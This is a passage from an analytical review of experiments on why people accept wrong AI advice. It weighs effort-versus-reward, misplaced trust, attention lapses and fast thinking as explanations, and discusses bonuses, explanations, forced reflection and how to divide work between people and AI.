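Reviewers must be able to bear the losses, though, and the payments shrink as the AI improves. Finding out the truth for certain earns an average of 0.44b when the AI is right 84% of the time and 0.056b when it is right 99% of the time. The employer would need to make b almost eight times as large to motivate the same effort. (The planted errors proposed by Yin and colleagues avoid this difficulty because the employer controls how common they are.)

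If nobody knows the right answers, an employer can compare workers with each other. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, look for agreement between workers that the AI's labels can't explain. Their method takes questions that the AI labelled the same way, measures how often two workers agree on the same question, and subtracts how often their answers to different questions match.

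Suppose that 80 in 100 photographs labelled "kettle" by the AI show kettles and the rest show jugs. Two workers who identify every photograph correctly always agree on the same photograph, and their answers to two different photographs match 68% of the time, so each scores 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. A worker who copies "kettle" every time agrees with an accurate colleague 80% of the time, whether they are judging the same photograph or different ones, and so scores zero.

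Zhang and colleagues tested the conditions for this on two sets of subjective labels and five types of language model, using simulated cheats. The method worked best against people who do some questions honestly and copy or guess the rest. It works less well against someone who works out an answer and then mixes it with the AI's, and the employer needs labels from an AI similar to the one the workers use. The method also has less to measure when the AI is good. If only 1 in 100 of the photographs showed a jug, the careful workers would score 0.02.

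Some employers reward a visible sign of effort instead. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a medical-device company that, to increase AI use, required about 5,000 employees to send an internal assistant at least 200 queries a month. Employees' monthly totals clustered at the target, and 31% of queries were repeats or unrelated to work. When the company lowered the target to 100, queries fell by 30%, and about nine-tenths of the drop came from repeated or off-task queries. Monthly sales per sales employee rose by 7%. If employees had a target for overruling the AI, or for minutes spent checking it, they would probably do some of that just to meet the target too.

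Paying for a quality that AI output tends to lack may work better. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) asked 200 people in one experiment and 400 in another to write short stories or product pitches, with or without an AI assistant. They paid half the participants for originality and half for technical quality. Participants with AI who were paid for originality kept using it but copied less of its text. Their writing was more varied, though clearly so only in the larger experiment, and its technical quality was slightly lower. This approach suits creative work but not tasks like reading X-rays, where the right answer is often the obvious one.

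### Salaries and late answers

A bonus for correct answers depends on someone eventually finding out which answers were correct. If the chance that this happens and the worker gets paid is s, the neutral bonus becomes

θ = λ/(P_H × s)

Suppose an employer audits one case in ten, and half the staff leave and forfeit their bonuses before the results arrive. Then s is 0.05, and the neutral bonus in the earlier example rises from 0.22 to 4.4. The worker now has a small chance of a large bonus some years away, which many would discount heavily. Some outcomes are never observed. A lender who overrules an AI and refuses a loan will not learn whether the applicant would have repaid.

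Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that delayed outcomes, subjective judgements and fixed salaries make their bonus harder to use. They consider medicine, law and content moderation better candidates because employers there tend to keep records of individual decisions. But those records rarely show whether a doctor or moderator thought about the case before looking at the AI's answer, which is what the bonus is supposed to reward.

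For salaried staff, the nearest equivalent is a performance review. AICPA & CIMA's *Rethinking incentives in the age of AI* (2026), a post from an association of accountants, recommends giving judgement and professional scepticism more weight in reviews and bonuses, and treating clear, well-structured work as a minimum standard. It cites experiments in which people paid for novelty used AI to develop their own ideas, while those paid for overall quality used it more for polishing. However, a manager may not be able to recognise scepticism in an employee who correctly approved the AI's answer 99 times out of 100.

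A plain bonus for accuracy can be paid without knowing how anyone reached an answer. It can't overshoot as the fixed bonus did, because it only increases the reward for being right. The evidence on whether it works is mixed. Participants in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* asked for AI advice less often when money was at stake, and those with access to advice gave more correct answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy neither raised raters' overall accuracy nor reduced their overreliance, though it seemed to help on the cases the AI got wrong.

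## Whether people weigh effort against reward

The bonuses offered by Holstein and colleagues changed how often people clicked "accept", but the rational-choice account makes broader predictions. If people compare the effort of checking with what they stand to gain, they should accept fewer wrong answers when errors become easier to find or correct answers pay more, and more wrong answers when the task becomes harder to do without help. An experimenter can change any of these conditions without changing the AI's accuracy, so someone who relied on the AI only because of its past accuracy would have no reason to behave differently.

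### Five experiments with mazes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested these predictions by asking online participants which of a maze's four exits the path from the start led to. Easy mazes were 10 × 10 grids, medium ones 25 × 25 and hard ones 50 × 50. The "AI" was a simulation that suggested the right exit for 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people got right alone in pilot tests.

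Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw an explanation, usually a highlighted line from the start to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could catch the error. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was. Overreliance in these studies is the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

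The paper doesn't give units for its estimates, but they are too large to be differences between percentages and look like log-odds. If so, an estimate of x means the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion fall by a factor of e^x. The last column of the table shows the effect on someone who would otherwise accept half of the wrong suggestions.

| Study | New participants | Comparison | Reduction (95% interval) | 50% falls to |
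|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Highlighted path against none, easy mazes | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 46% |
| 1 | | The same, medium mazes | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 29% |
| 1 | | The same, hard mazes | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 15% |
| 2 | 170 | Highlighted path against written path, medium mazes | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 16% |
| 2 | | The same, hard mazes | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 16% |
| 3 | 31 | Path that stops at the wall against none, hard mazes | 3.34 (1.31 to 5.36) | 3% |
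| 4 | 114 | 50 cents against 1 cent per correct maze, hard mazes | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 28% |

A fifth study had 76 participants, which brings the total to 731 different people. The paper's sample sizes add up to 1,156 because Study 2 reused 170 people from Study 1, and Study 3 reused 255 people from the first two. Some comparisons in Studies 2 and 3 are therefore between people recruited at different times, not people randomly assigned to different explanations.

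In Study 1, the highlighted path clearly helped on hard mazes, where tracing a route unaided takes the most effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues also conclude that it made no difference on easy mazes, but the interval there is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one on hard mazes. Maze difficulty mattered far more than the highlighted path. Among people who saw only the suggestion, the odds of accepting a wrong one were about 50 times higher on medium mazes than on easy ones. This fits the account, but people are also less likely to find the right exit themselves on harder mazes, so the result isn't due to effort alone.

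Study 2 used the same mazes but made the explanation harder to use. Instead of seeing the route as a highlighted line, participants read it as a list of words ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace on the maze. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the line, and about as many as people who had no explanation.

In Study 3, by contrast, 16 people saw a highlighted path that stopped where it hit a wall, and another 15 saw one that continued in blue. None of those 15 accepted a wrong suggestion, but they saw only about 45 between them, so the true acceptance rate could be a few per cent.

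Study 4 varied the reward, paying each participant 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The higher rate cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by about 60%, a modest response to a fifty-fold increase. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the time, so even perfect checking would have earned an average of only an extra quarter of a cent per maze at the lower rate. At the study's base pay of $12 an hour, that equals less than a second's pay. At the higher rate, the gain equals more than half a minute's pay. If only money had mattered, almost nobody would have checked for 1 cent. Some participants said they enjoyed the mazes, which would give them a reason to check at either rate. Because everyone experienced both rates, some may also have guessed what the researchers expected.

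Study 5 measured how many credits participants would give up for an explanation. At first, they chose between doing a maze with the suggestion alone for 100 credits and doing one with an explanation for 50. Whenever they chose the explanation, its next offer was meant to fall, and whenever they turned it down, the offer rose. After five choices, the offer should be close to the amount at which they value the two options equally. Someone who ends at 70 credits, for example, is giving up 30 for the explanation.

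Participants gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one. On medium mazes, 100 credits were worth 10 cents, so the 19-credit difference is just under 2 cents a maze.

These amounts are rough. Under the formula printed in the paper, if someone chooses the explanation twice in a row, its offer falls from 50 credits to 25 and then rises to 37.5. Someone who always chose it would end at about 33 credits and appear to value it at 67, when a correct search would give about 98. The same formula applied to every explanation, so the rankings are more reliable than the amounts. Participants also earned credits only for correct answers, so they were paying partly for a better chance of being right.

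### Why earlier explanations had made no difference

Before these studies, researchers had repeatedly found that explanations didn't stop people from accepting wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the explanations in those experiments hadn't made checking any easier. Reading an AI's argument about a comprehension question takes about as much effort as reading the passage. If an AI explains its calorie estimate for a photographed meal by listing the calories in each ingredient, checking the list is as hard as estimating the total. The written routes in Study 2 also didn't make checking easier, and they didn't help either.

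This explains the earlier results well, but it came after them. Vasconcelos and colleagues first preregistered two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The hard version used five paragraphs instead of one, and the AI's explanation highlighted the answer in the text. They stopped both studies early because the effects didn't look large, then switched to mazes. They suspect that five paragraphs weren't much harder than one, since many participants described skimming for key words. That is plausible, but the supporting evidence therefore comes from a task they chose because it allowed large differences in effort.

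The maze explanations also revealed errors more plainly than most explanations do, because a wrong suggestion always came with a visibly impossible path. In the studies of the web-browsing agent Magentic-UI, an interface that made the agent's work easier to inspect didn't lead people to reject more wrong answers.

### Fact-checking with an AI assistant

An explanation can also be easy to read and make errors harder to spot. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked online workers to judge whether sentences from a chatbot's answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web for each sentence, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of this output or none of it.

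The main comparison covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It was right about 60.5% of them.

| What raters saw | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

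(The paper doesn't state the figure of 45%, but it follows from the other figures in the row and the AI's accuracy.)

Jain and colleagues measure overreliance by how much worse raters do with help than without it on sentences the AI gets wrong. By this measure, the full output caused a lot of overreliance and the evidence alone caused none. Only the group that saw search results and evidence was significantly more accurate overall than the unassisted group.

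The effort of checking could explain part of this. Raters who see quotations but no verdict have to reach an answer from the evidence, though the quotations save them the work of finding sources. When a verdict is shown, they can accept it and stop reading.

However, every kind of help made raters slower than having no help. Raters who saw the full output still did worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong. They can't have been saving time compared with working alone, although they may have found the work less demanding. A more likely reason is that the AI's reasoning supported its verdict whether or not the verdict was right. Following that reasoning could make a mistake more convincing, whereas following the AI's path in the mazes exposed its mistake. For the rational-choice account, the relevant effort is the effort needed to find an error, which can increase even as the explanation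 gets easier to follow.

Another group saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. These raters didn't overrely on the AI when it was wrong, but they also didn't benefit when it was right. They had about twice as much text to read as any other group, and Jain and colleagues suggest they may have ignored it.

Paying raters for accuracy didn't solve the problem. In further groups, raters earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were at least 80% accurate. Raters worked more slowly when a bonus was available. Among those without AI help, accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from about 61% without the bonus to 67% with it. But raters with the full output still did much worse on those sentences than unassisted raters with the same bonus. The 80% target was well above the average score in any group, so some raters may have thought it was out of reach.

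The best form of help also changed as raters gained experience. In a later round, unassisted raters judged 74.1% of the least certain sentences correctly, and showing them evidence no longer made a clear difference. Their accuracy fell to 70.0% when they were shown the full output with the AI's confidence. Practised raters are probably quicker at finding evidence themselves, so the AI's evidence saves them less effort.

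### Higher stakes and shorter deadlines

The idea that people check machines more carefully when they must answer for the result dates back to at least 2000. That year, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that people accountable for their accuracy relied less on automated aids and were less likely to follow a recommendation that other evidence contradicted. This kind of accountability raises a person's stake in the result.

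Recent experiments with money show a similar effect, but a smaller one than the account might suggest. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In three of the experiments, with more than 800 participants each, some people gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for saying they didn't know. The others answered with no money at stake.

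| | No money at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for AI advice, out of six (Study 2) | 5.44 | 4.93 |
| Requests for AI advice, out of six (Study 3) | 5.27 | 4.53 |
| Correct with AI available (Study 2) | 10% | 17% |
| Correct with AI available (Study 3) | 11% | 16% |
| Correct with AI advice always shown (Study 4) | 7% | 14% |
| Correct without AI (Study 3) | 28% | 27% |

In Studies 3 and 4, money improved accuracy only for people who had access to the AI, so it seems to have made them more willing to reject bad advice rather than better at remembering films. Some may have looked up the answers elsewhere, which the researchers didn't record. The effect is in the direction that the rational-choice account predicts.

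The desire to save effort can't explain why participants followed so much wrong advice. Saying "I don't know" takes no more effort than copying the AI, and it would have paid better. In Study 3, participants with money at stake and access to the AI answered 16% of questions correctly and declined to answer 8%, so they were wrong on about 76%. They lost an average of 6 cents a question. Those without AI lost about half a cent, mainly because they declined to answer 41% of the time.

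Overconfidence better explains why participants answered. In Study 2, those who had AI advice and stood to gain or lose money rated their confidence at an average of 73.5 out of 100, but only 17% of their answers were correct. If they took that rating as their chance of being right, they would have expected to gain 4.7 cents by answering, so answering was sensible given what they believed.

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) found evidence against the prediction. He asked 52 people to diagnose a fictional disease in pictures of creatures built from blocks, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 pictures. In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and participants could earn a £1.50 bonus, which shrank if their accuracy was below 75% and fell to zero at 60%. In the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening and the bonus was £4.50, which shrank below 90%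 and fell to zero at 75%.

Someone who accepted all the AI's answers would have been 70% accurate and kept about two-thirds of the smaller bonus but none of the larger one, so the high-stakes group had much more reason to question the AI. They took longer over each picture but gave more wrong answers on the pictures the AI got wrong.

In Johnson's low-stakes group, longer thought was associated with a better chance of keeping an initially correct answer when the AI disagreed. In the high-stakes group, that association was close to zero. These estimates suggest something weaker than his conclusion that people under high stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they thought. The study was small, and both groups gave the task a median importance rating of 5 out of 5, so it is unclear how far the story and the money changed what participants felt was at stake.

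Still, higher stakes led people to work longer without becoming more accurate, as happened with the fact-checkers who had the full output. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues found much the same without AI in *Cognitive Biases*. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi standard reasoning problems, and very high payments raised response times by 40% but barely improved performance. People in these experiments seem to respond to rewards by trying harder, as the account assumes. But the extra effort often achieves little, and the account also assumes that people know what it will achieve.

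Time pressure makes careful work harder, so it should increase reliance on AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment with 28 participants, the average weight of advice (how far people move toward the AI's answer) rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, which isn't necessarily a mistake. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, describes earlier work in which people were more likely to switch to the AI's recommendation when they had more time. More time may also help people read and understand the AI's advice.

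Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, varied time pressure and payment. Across three experiments, 1,372 people worked on reasoning problems that tend to prompt a quick wrong answer, and some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some problems and wrong on others. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Time pressure in the second experiment and payment for each correct answer in the third changed people's accuracy, but the pattern remained. The third experiment also gave feedback on each answer, so any improvement could have come from learning that the chatbot made mistakes rather than from the payment.

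### AI use that saves little time

All these experiments test whether people respond to effort and reward, but people can respond to both and still misjudge how much effort the AI saves. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, report three preregistered studies, with a total of 2,691 participants, on tasks that took most people a minute or two. For example, participants had to add 27 and 56, name another word for "enjoy", find a spelling mistake or write a thank-you message. Each of the 12 kinds of task had an easy and a harder version.

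In the first study, 498 people did four tasks each and could ask a chatbot for help. They used it on 47% of tasks, while a separate group had predicted 33%. On the easy versions, people used it 38% of the time, nearly double the predicted 20%. Those who used the chatbot weren't significantly faster and reported slightly more mental effort. However, this comparison could be misleading because people may have used the chatbot on tasks they found difficult.

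The second study avoided this problem by randomly assigning 1,001 people to work with or without the chatbot. A sample of 600 people, 307 of whom were also among the 1,001, predicted how much time and effort the tasks would take.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
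| Effort alone (7-point scale) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People knew roughly how long they would take alone but thought the chatbot would be twice as fast as it was. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, even though 41% of prompts were copies of the instructions. On the easy versions, using the chatbot made people about 10 seconds slower.

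Yu and colleagues describe this use of AI as inefficient because it saved no meaningful time or effort. Their figures support the claim about time more than the claim about effort, since people randomly assigned to have the chatbot reported about a quarter less effort than those without it. In the rational-choice account, unpleasantness matters as well as time, so someone who dislikes mental arithmetic might reasonably take a few more seconds to avoid it. The chatbot may also have improved the work slightly. The researchers discarded as wrong or poor 2.3% of answers from people who used it, compared with 4.7% from people who worked alone.

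The third study, with 592 people, tested how earlier use of the chatbot affected later use. Participants first did two tasks with the chatbot, did two without it, or filled in a personality questionnaire. They then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. Those who had used it before chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also less inclined to agree that the tasks were faster without it. Working alone first didn't reduce use below the questionnaire group's level.

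Part of this carryover could be sensible, because someone who has just learned how the chatbot works finds it easier to use again. But people who chose the chatbot took about 7 seconds longer than those who didn't, so practice hadn't made it the faster option. People made this choice right after the first tasks, and the effect may fade within hours.

### Choices based on mistaken costs

In these studies, both the people who used the chatbot and those who didn't often said they had chosen the faster option. They seem to have been comparing how long each option would take, but some of them misjudged it.

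Under the earlier formula, such a mistake can lead people to accept the AI's answer when they would do better to solve the problem themselves. Suppose someone values their time at $12 an hour, has $1 at stake, and is ten percentage points more accurate than the AI. Solving is worth 10 cents more than accepting, before counting the time. If they think accepting will save 55.7 seconds, they value the saving at about 18.6 cents and accept. If it really saves 7.5 seconds, the saving is worth only 2.5 cents, and they lose 7.5 cents by accepting.

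This choice is rational only in that it is the best one given the person's beliefs. Holstein and colleagues have a stronger sense in mind when they say people can overrely even with perfect information. To choose differently, a person with the right figures needs a larger stake or an easier way to check, while this person needs only an accurate measure of the time involved.

Keeping a mistaken estimate can be reasonable. The person in the example loses 7.5 cents each time, and finding the error would mean timing similar tasks done with and without the chatbot. That isn't worth the trouble for one thank-you message, but it would be for someone who uses a chatbot for such tasks every day. The participants in Yu and colleagues' third study had little chance to discover such an error, because they had done their first tasks either with the chatbot or without it.

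If the account allows any belief about effort, it can explain every choice after the event by supposing that the person expected to save enough effort. To test it, researchers have to measure the belief separately from the choice. Yu and colleagues did this for averages, but they didn't compare each person's predictions with their behaviour, so they can't say whether the people who expected the largest savings used AI most.

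Researchers could test this more directly by telling half the participants how long each task takes with and without the chatbot. If people are weighing time, those who see the figures should use the chatbot less on the easy tasks. If they use it just as often, they may be doing so to avoid mental effort or out of habit.

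## Trust, mistaken beliefs and bias as rival explanations

If people keep using a chatbot on easy tasks after learning that it saves them no time, they can't simply be weighing time against pay. Researchers have at least three other explanations for why people accept wrong advice, none of which requires anyone to decide that checking isn't worth the effort. People may trust the AI more than its record justifies, they may be focused on something else when it makes a mistake, or they may accept its answer before thinking it through.

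### Trust that exceeds reliability

Lee and See argue that because operators can't fully understand a complex machine, especially in situations nobody anticipated, trust guides how much they rely on it. That trust may not match the machine's actual reliability. In one of their examples, pilots trusted an autopilot so much that they failed to take manual control even as it crashed an Airbus A320.

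Saving effort is a poor explanation for that crash. The pilots' own lives were at stake, so the effort of taking over would barely lower the acceptance threshold. A mistaken belief about what the autopilot could handle explains their behaviour much better.

In the threshold model, a person with misplaced trust uses a mistaken belief about P_AI in place of its true value, but the rest of the calculation can still be sensible. Lee and See define misuse as a failure in which people "inadvertently" violate critical assumptions about the automation. The marketplace reviewer knows how often her AI is wrong and accepts its labels deliberately, so she isn't misusing it in their sense.

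### Attention that is elsewhere

"Complacency" usually means failing to monitor an automated system closely enough, and "automation bias" means following an aid without properly checking it against other evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and proposed a joint explanation based on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention.

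This explanation does not require a mistaken belief or a dislike of effort. An operator might know exactly how often the system fails, care a great deal about catching failures, and still miss one while she answers a radio call. The comparison in the threshold model would favour checking, but she never makes that comparison.

A defender of the effort account could reply that watching the automated system takes attention away from the radio. This explains why an operator would look away when the radio matters more, but not why she would look away when she would have chosen to watch the system if she had stopped to think.

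### Fast thinking and forced reflection

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, start from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. People seldom think deliberately because it takes more effort. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people form a general rule about how competent the AI is and apply it to every recommendation, rarely examining each one. An explanation may then work only as a sign of competence, regardless of its content.

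If that is right, interrupting the fast thinking should help. Doctors and pilots use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose, and researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them on 199 online participants. Each participant looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both and explained its choice of replacement. In a quarter of the scored questions, the AI failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and so suggested removing the wrong one.

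Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and in one version they also saw the AI's confidence figure when it was low. Of the three forcing designs, one made people answer before seeing the suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third made them click a button to reveal it. Each participant used two designs in turn.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forced reflection |
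|---|---|---|---|
| **Ingredient to remove** | | | |
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| **Whole swap** | | | |
| Correct, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 30% | 26% |

Forced reflection clearly reduced how often people followed the AI in removing the wrong ingredient. The difference in how often they followed wrong advice on the whole swap could be due to chance. Forced reflection also did not raise accuracy over all the questions. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people removed the correct ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forced reflection. They seem to have become more sceptical of good advice as well as bad.

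The effort account predicts much the same result, because each forcing design also changes how much effort people save by accepting the advice. Someone who has already answered has done the work. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds anyway can study the picture of the meal without losing time, and someone who has to click for advice no longer gets it without effort. A better test would fill the 30 seconds with an unrelated puzzle, which would still interrupt fast thinking without reducing the extra effort of studying the meal.

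Participants also had little money at stake. The best performer in each of three batches won $3, an average of 3.5 cents for each of the 260 people recruited, or about 12 seconds' pay at the study's rate of $10 an hour. Anyone weighing only effort against money would have accepted the advice.

One result fits the fast-thinking account better. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants four questions about how much they enjoy demanding thought, a trait called need for cognition. People who enjoy it should mind the effort less and so accept less wrong advice. But when immediate advice was wrong, those who scored high on the trait removed the correct ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 9% for those who scored low. With forced reflection, the figures rose to 29% and 26%. Enjoying thought seems to have made no difference until something prompted people to think, though four questions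 can only roughly measure how much someone minds effort.

Buçinca and colleagues also report a trade-off in which the designs that worked best were the least popular, but the ratings support this only weakly. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice, but not significantly harder, less trustworthy or less pleasant to use. Much of the evidence is a correlation across participants, in which those who trusted the AI or liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

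### One acceptance with several possible causes

With beliefs in place of true accuracies, a person accepts when

believed P_AI ≥ believed P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara are each right 90% of the time and know it. They gain 1 for a correct answer and lose 1 for a wrong one. Their AI is right 75% of the time, and all three accept its advice.

| | Believed P_AI | Effort cost (λ) | Threshold | Value of accepting | Value of solving |
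|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Ben | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Clara | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

The last two columns use the AI's true accuracy. Anna overestimates the AI. Ben and Clara both have the figures right, but Ben finds the work laborious, while Clara doesn't mind it but clicks "accept" while thinking about something else. All three accept 25 wrong answers in every hundred cases. By their own standards, Anna and Clara each lose 0.26 per case and Ben gains 0.10.

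Telling them the AI's true accuracy would change only Anna's choice. Doubling the reward and the penalty would raise Ben's threshold to 0.80, so he would start solving. No reward would persuade Anna to do the same, because her threshold cannot exceed 0.90 and she thinks the AI is right 92% of the time.

Real people may have some of each problem. Suppose Dev has the same accuracy and stake, believes the AI is right 82% of the time and has an effort cost of 0.20. His threshold is 0.80, so he accepts. He would solve instead if he knew the AI's true accuracy or if his effort cost fell to 0.10. His acceptance depends on both his trust and his effort cost, so asking which one "really" caused it is pointless.

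Overconfidence raises the threshold and underconfidence lowers it. If Clara thought she was right only 75% of the time, her threshold would fall to 0.73 and she would accept the advice even when paying full attention.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how each change should affect the acceptance of wrong advice if only one explanation were true.

| Change | Effort against reward | Misplaced trust | Lapses of attention | Fast thinking | Do the predictions differ? |
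|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay for correct answers | Falls | No change in people who think the AI is more accurate than they are | Little change while other tasks compete | Falls if pay prompts reflection | **Yes**, between effort and trust |
| Accurate confidence scores | Falls where the AI is unsure | Falls where the AI is unsure | Falls if low scores attract attention | Little change if people ignore the scores | Hardly |
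| Cheaper checking | Falls | Falls less, since people expect few errors | Falls if checking takes less attention | Little change unless errors are obvious | Partly |
| Forced delay | Falls if people can work during the wait | No change | No change | Falls | **Yes**, between trust and fast thinking; between effort and fast thinking only if something else fills the wait |
| Practice with feedback | No change if beliefs were already correct | Falls | Little change | Falls if people see their shortcuts fail | **Yes**, between effort and trust |

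Confidence scores are a weak test because they help Ben almost as much as Anna. Both should look harder at a case when the AI has only a 55% chance of being right. In the meal experiment, adding a confidence score made no detectable difference. This fits fast thinking better than the other explanations, although some participants may not have understood the score.

Raising pay distinguishes the effort explanation from the trust explanation, but not from the fast-thinking explanation. When a larger reward led people in the maze experiments to accept fewer wrong suggestions, they may have calculated that checking had become worthwhile, or they may have started to take the task seriously. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to vary the reward over several steps and see whether people start checking at the level predicted from their accuracy and the effort checking takes.

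### Less effort, but too little weight on the AI

The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues shows that the same people can put in less effort because of an AI and still follow it too little. In the first stage, 1,501 US adults each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. With each statement, they saw the probability that it was true, as estimated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities and told participants so. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of their own probability estimates. They saw the right answer after each statement.

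Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%, as the effort account predicts. Excluding the lottery, finding the truth would earn a participant an average of 17.5 cents more than following the AI when it gives a probability of 50%, but only 1.75 cents more when it gives 95%.

Yet participants gave the AI too little weight. They got 73.5% of statements right, almost the same as if they had copied it (73.3%). When the AI's estimate was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so their own research helped. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. Saving effort can't explain why they overruled it in those cases, because following it would have been quicker and more accurate.

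People may give an AI too little weight because they doubt it or because they overrate their own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues separated the two by estimating how participants combined the AI's figure with what they knew or found out themselves. Correcting the doubt alone would have raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, correcting the overconfidence alone by 1.7, and combining the evidence perfectly by 2.2. The researchers hadn't preregistered this analysis, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence by the same rule. But the raw answers also suggest overconfidence, since 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true.

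In a simpler version of the estimates, participants gave their own evidence 1.6 times its proper weight and the AI's evidence 0.8 times. The weights apply to the logarithm of the odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence can be added together. Suppose a statement starts out equally likely to be true or false. The AI gives it an 80% chance of being true, and a participant's own research would justify only 30%. Combining the two correctly gives a 63% chance that the statement is true. With the estimated weights, the participant arrives at 44% and calls it false.

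Lower effort and overconfidence can occur together because they affect different steps. A confident AI prediction leads people to do less research, and they then trust the little they found too much. Overconfidence was worst among those who reported using no outside sources. Doing less research did little harm by itself. Showing people the AI's prediction lowered the chance that their own evidence pointed to the right answer by about 0.1 percentage points overall, and by 2.7 points when the AI gave the statement less than a 25% chance of being true.

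*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight. The fact-checking paper attributes this to doubt about the AI rather than overconfidence. It suggests that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice, but two experiments on such different tasks can't establish this.

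Agarwal and colleagues derived the best policy for fact-checking from a single curve, which shows how often people are right at each probability the AI might display. The AI should decide wherever people do worse than it does, which is the case for statements it gives a probability below 33% or above 69%. People should decide the rest, and the shape of the curve implies that they should see the AI's exact figure. A second experiment tested this policy and several others.

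| Who decides | Correct | Average seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's figure | 68.9% | 48 |
| People, with the AI's figure | 72.3% | 45 |
| AI when confident, people otherwise without its figure | 74.7% | 16 |
| AI when confident, people otherwise with its figure | 74.9% | 20 |

(Automated statements are counted as taking zero time.) Each policy's predicted accuracy was within about two percentage points of its actual accuracy. An employer can use this method to divide the work without knowing whether effort, trust or bias shapes the curve, but needs to know the cause to change the curve, for example by paying more.

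The curve also shows how the division of work changes as AI improves. GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access, gets 86.4% of the statements right. If people responded to its figures as they did to GPT-4o's, they should handle 13.9% of statements instead of 45.5%, and would improve on full automation by less than half a percentage point. Even this gain may be an overestimate, because a recheck of 20 of the model's supposed errors traced 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

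### Why experience may not correct mistaken trust

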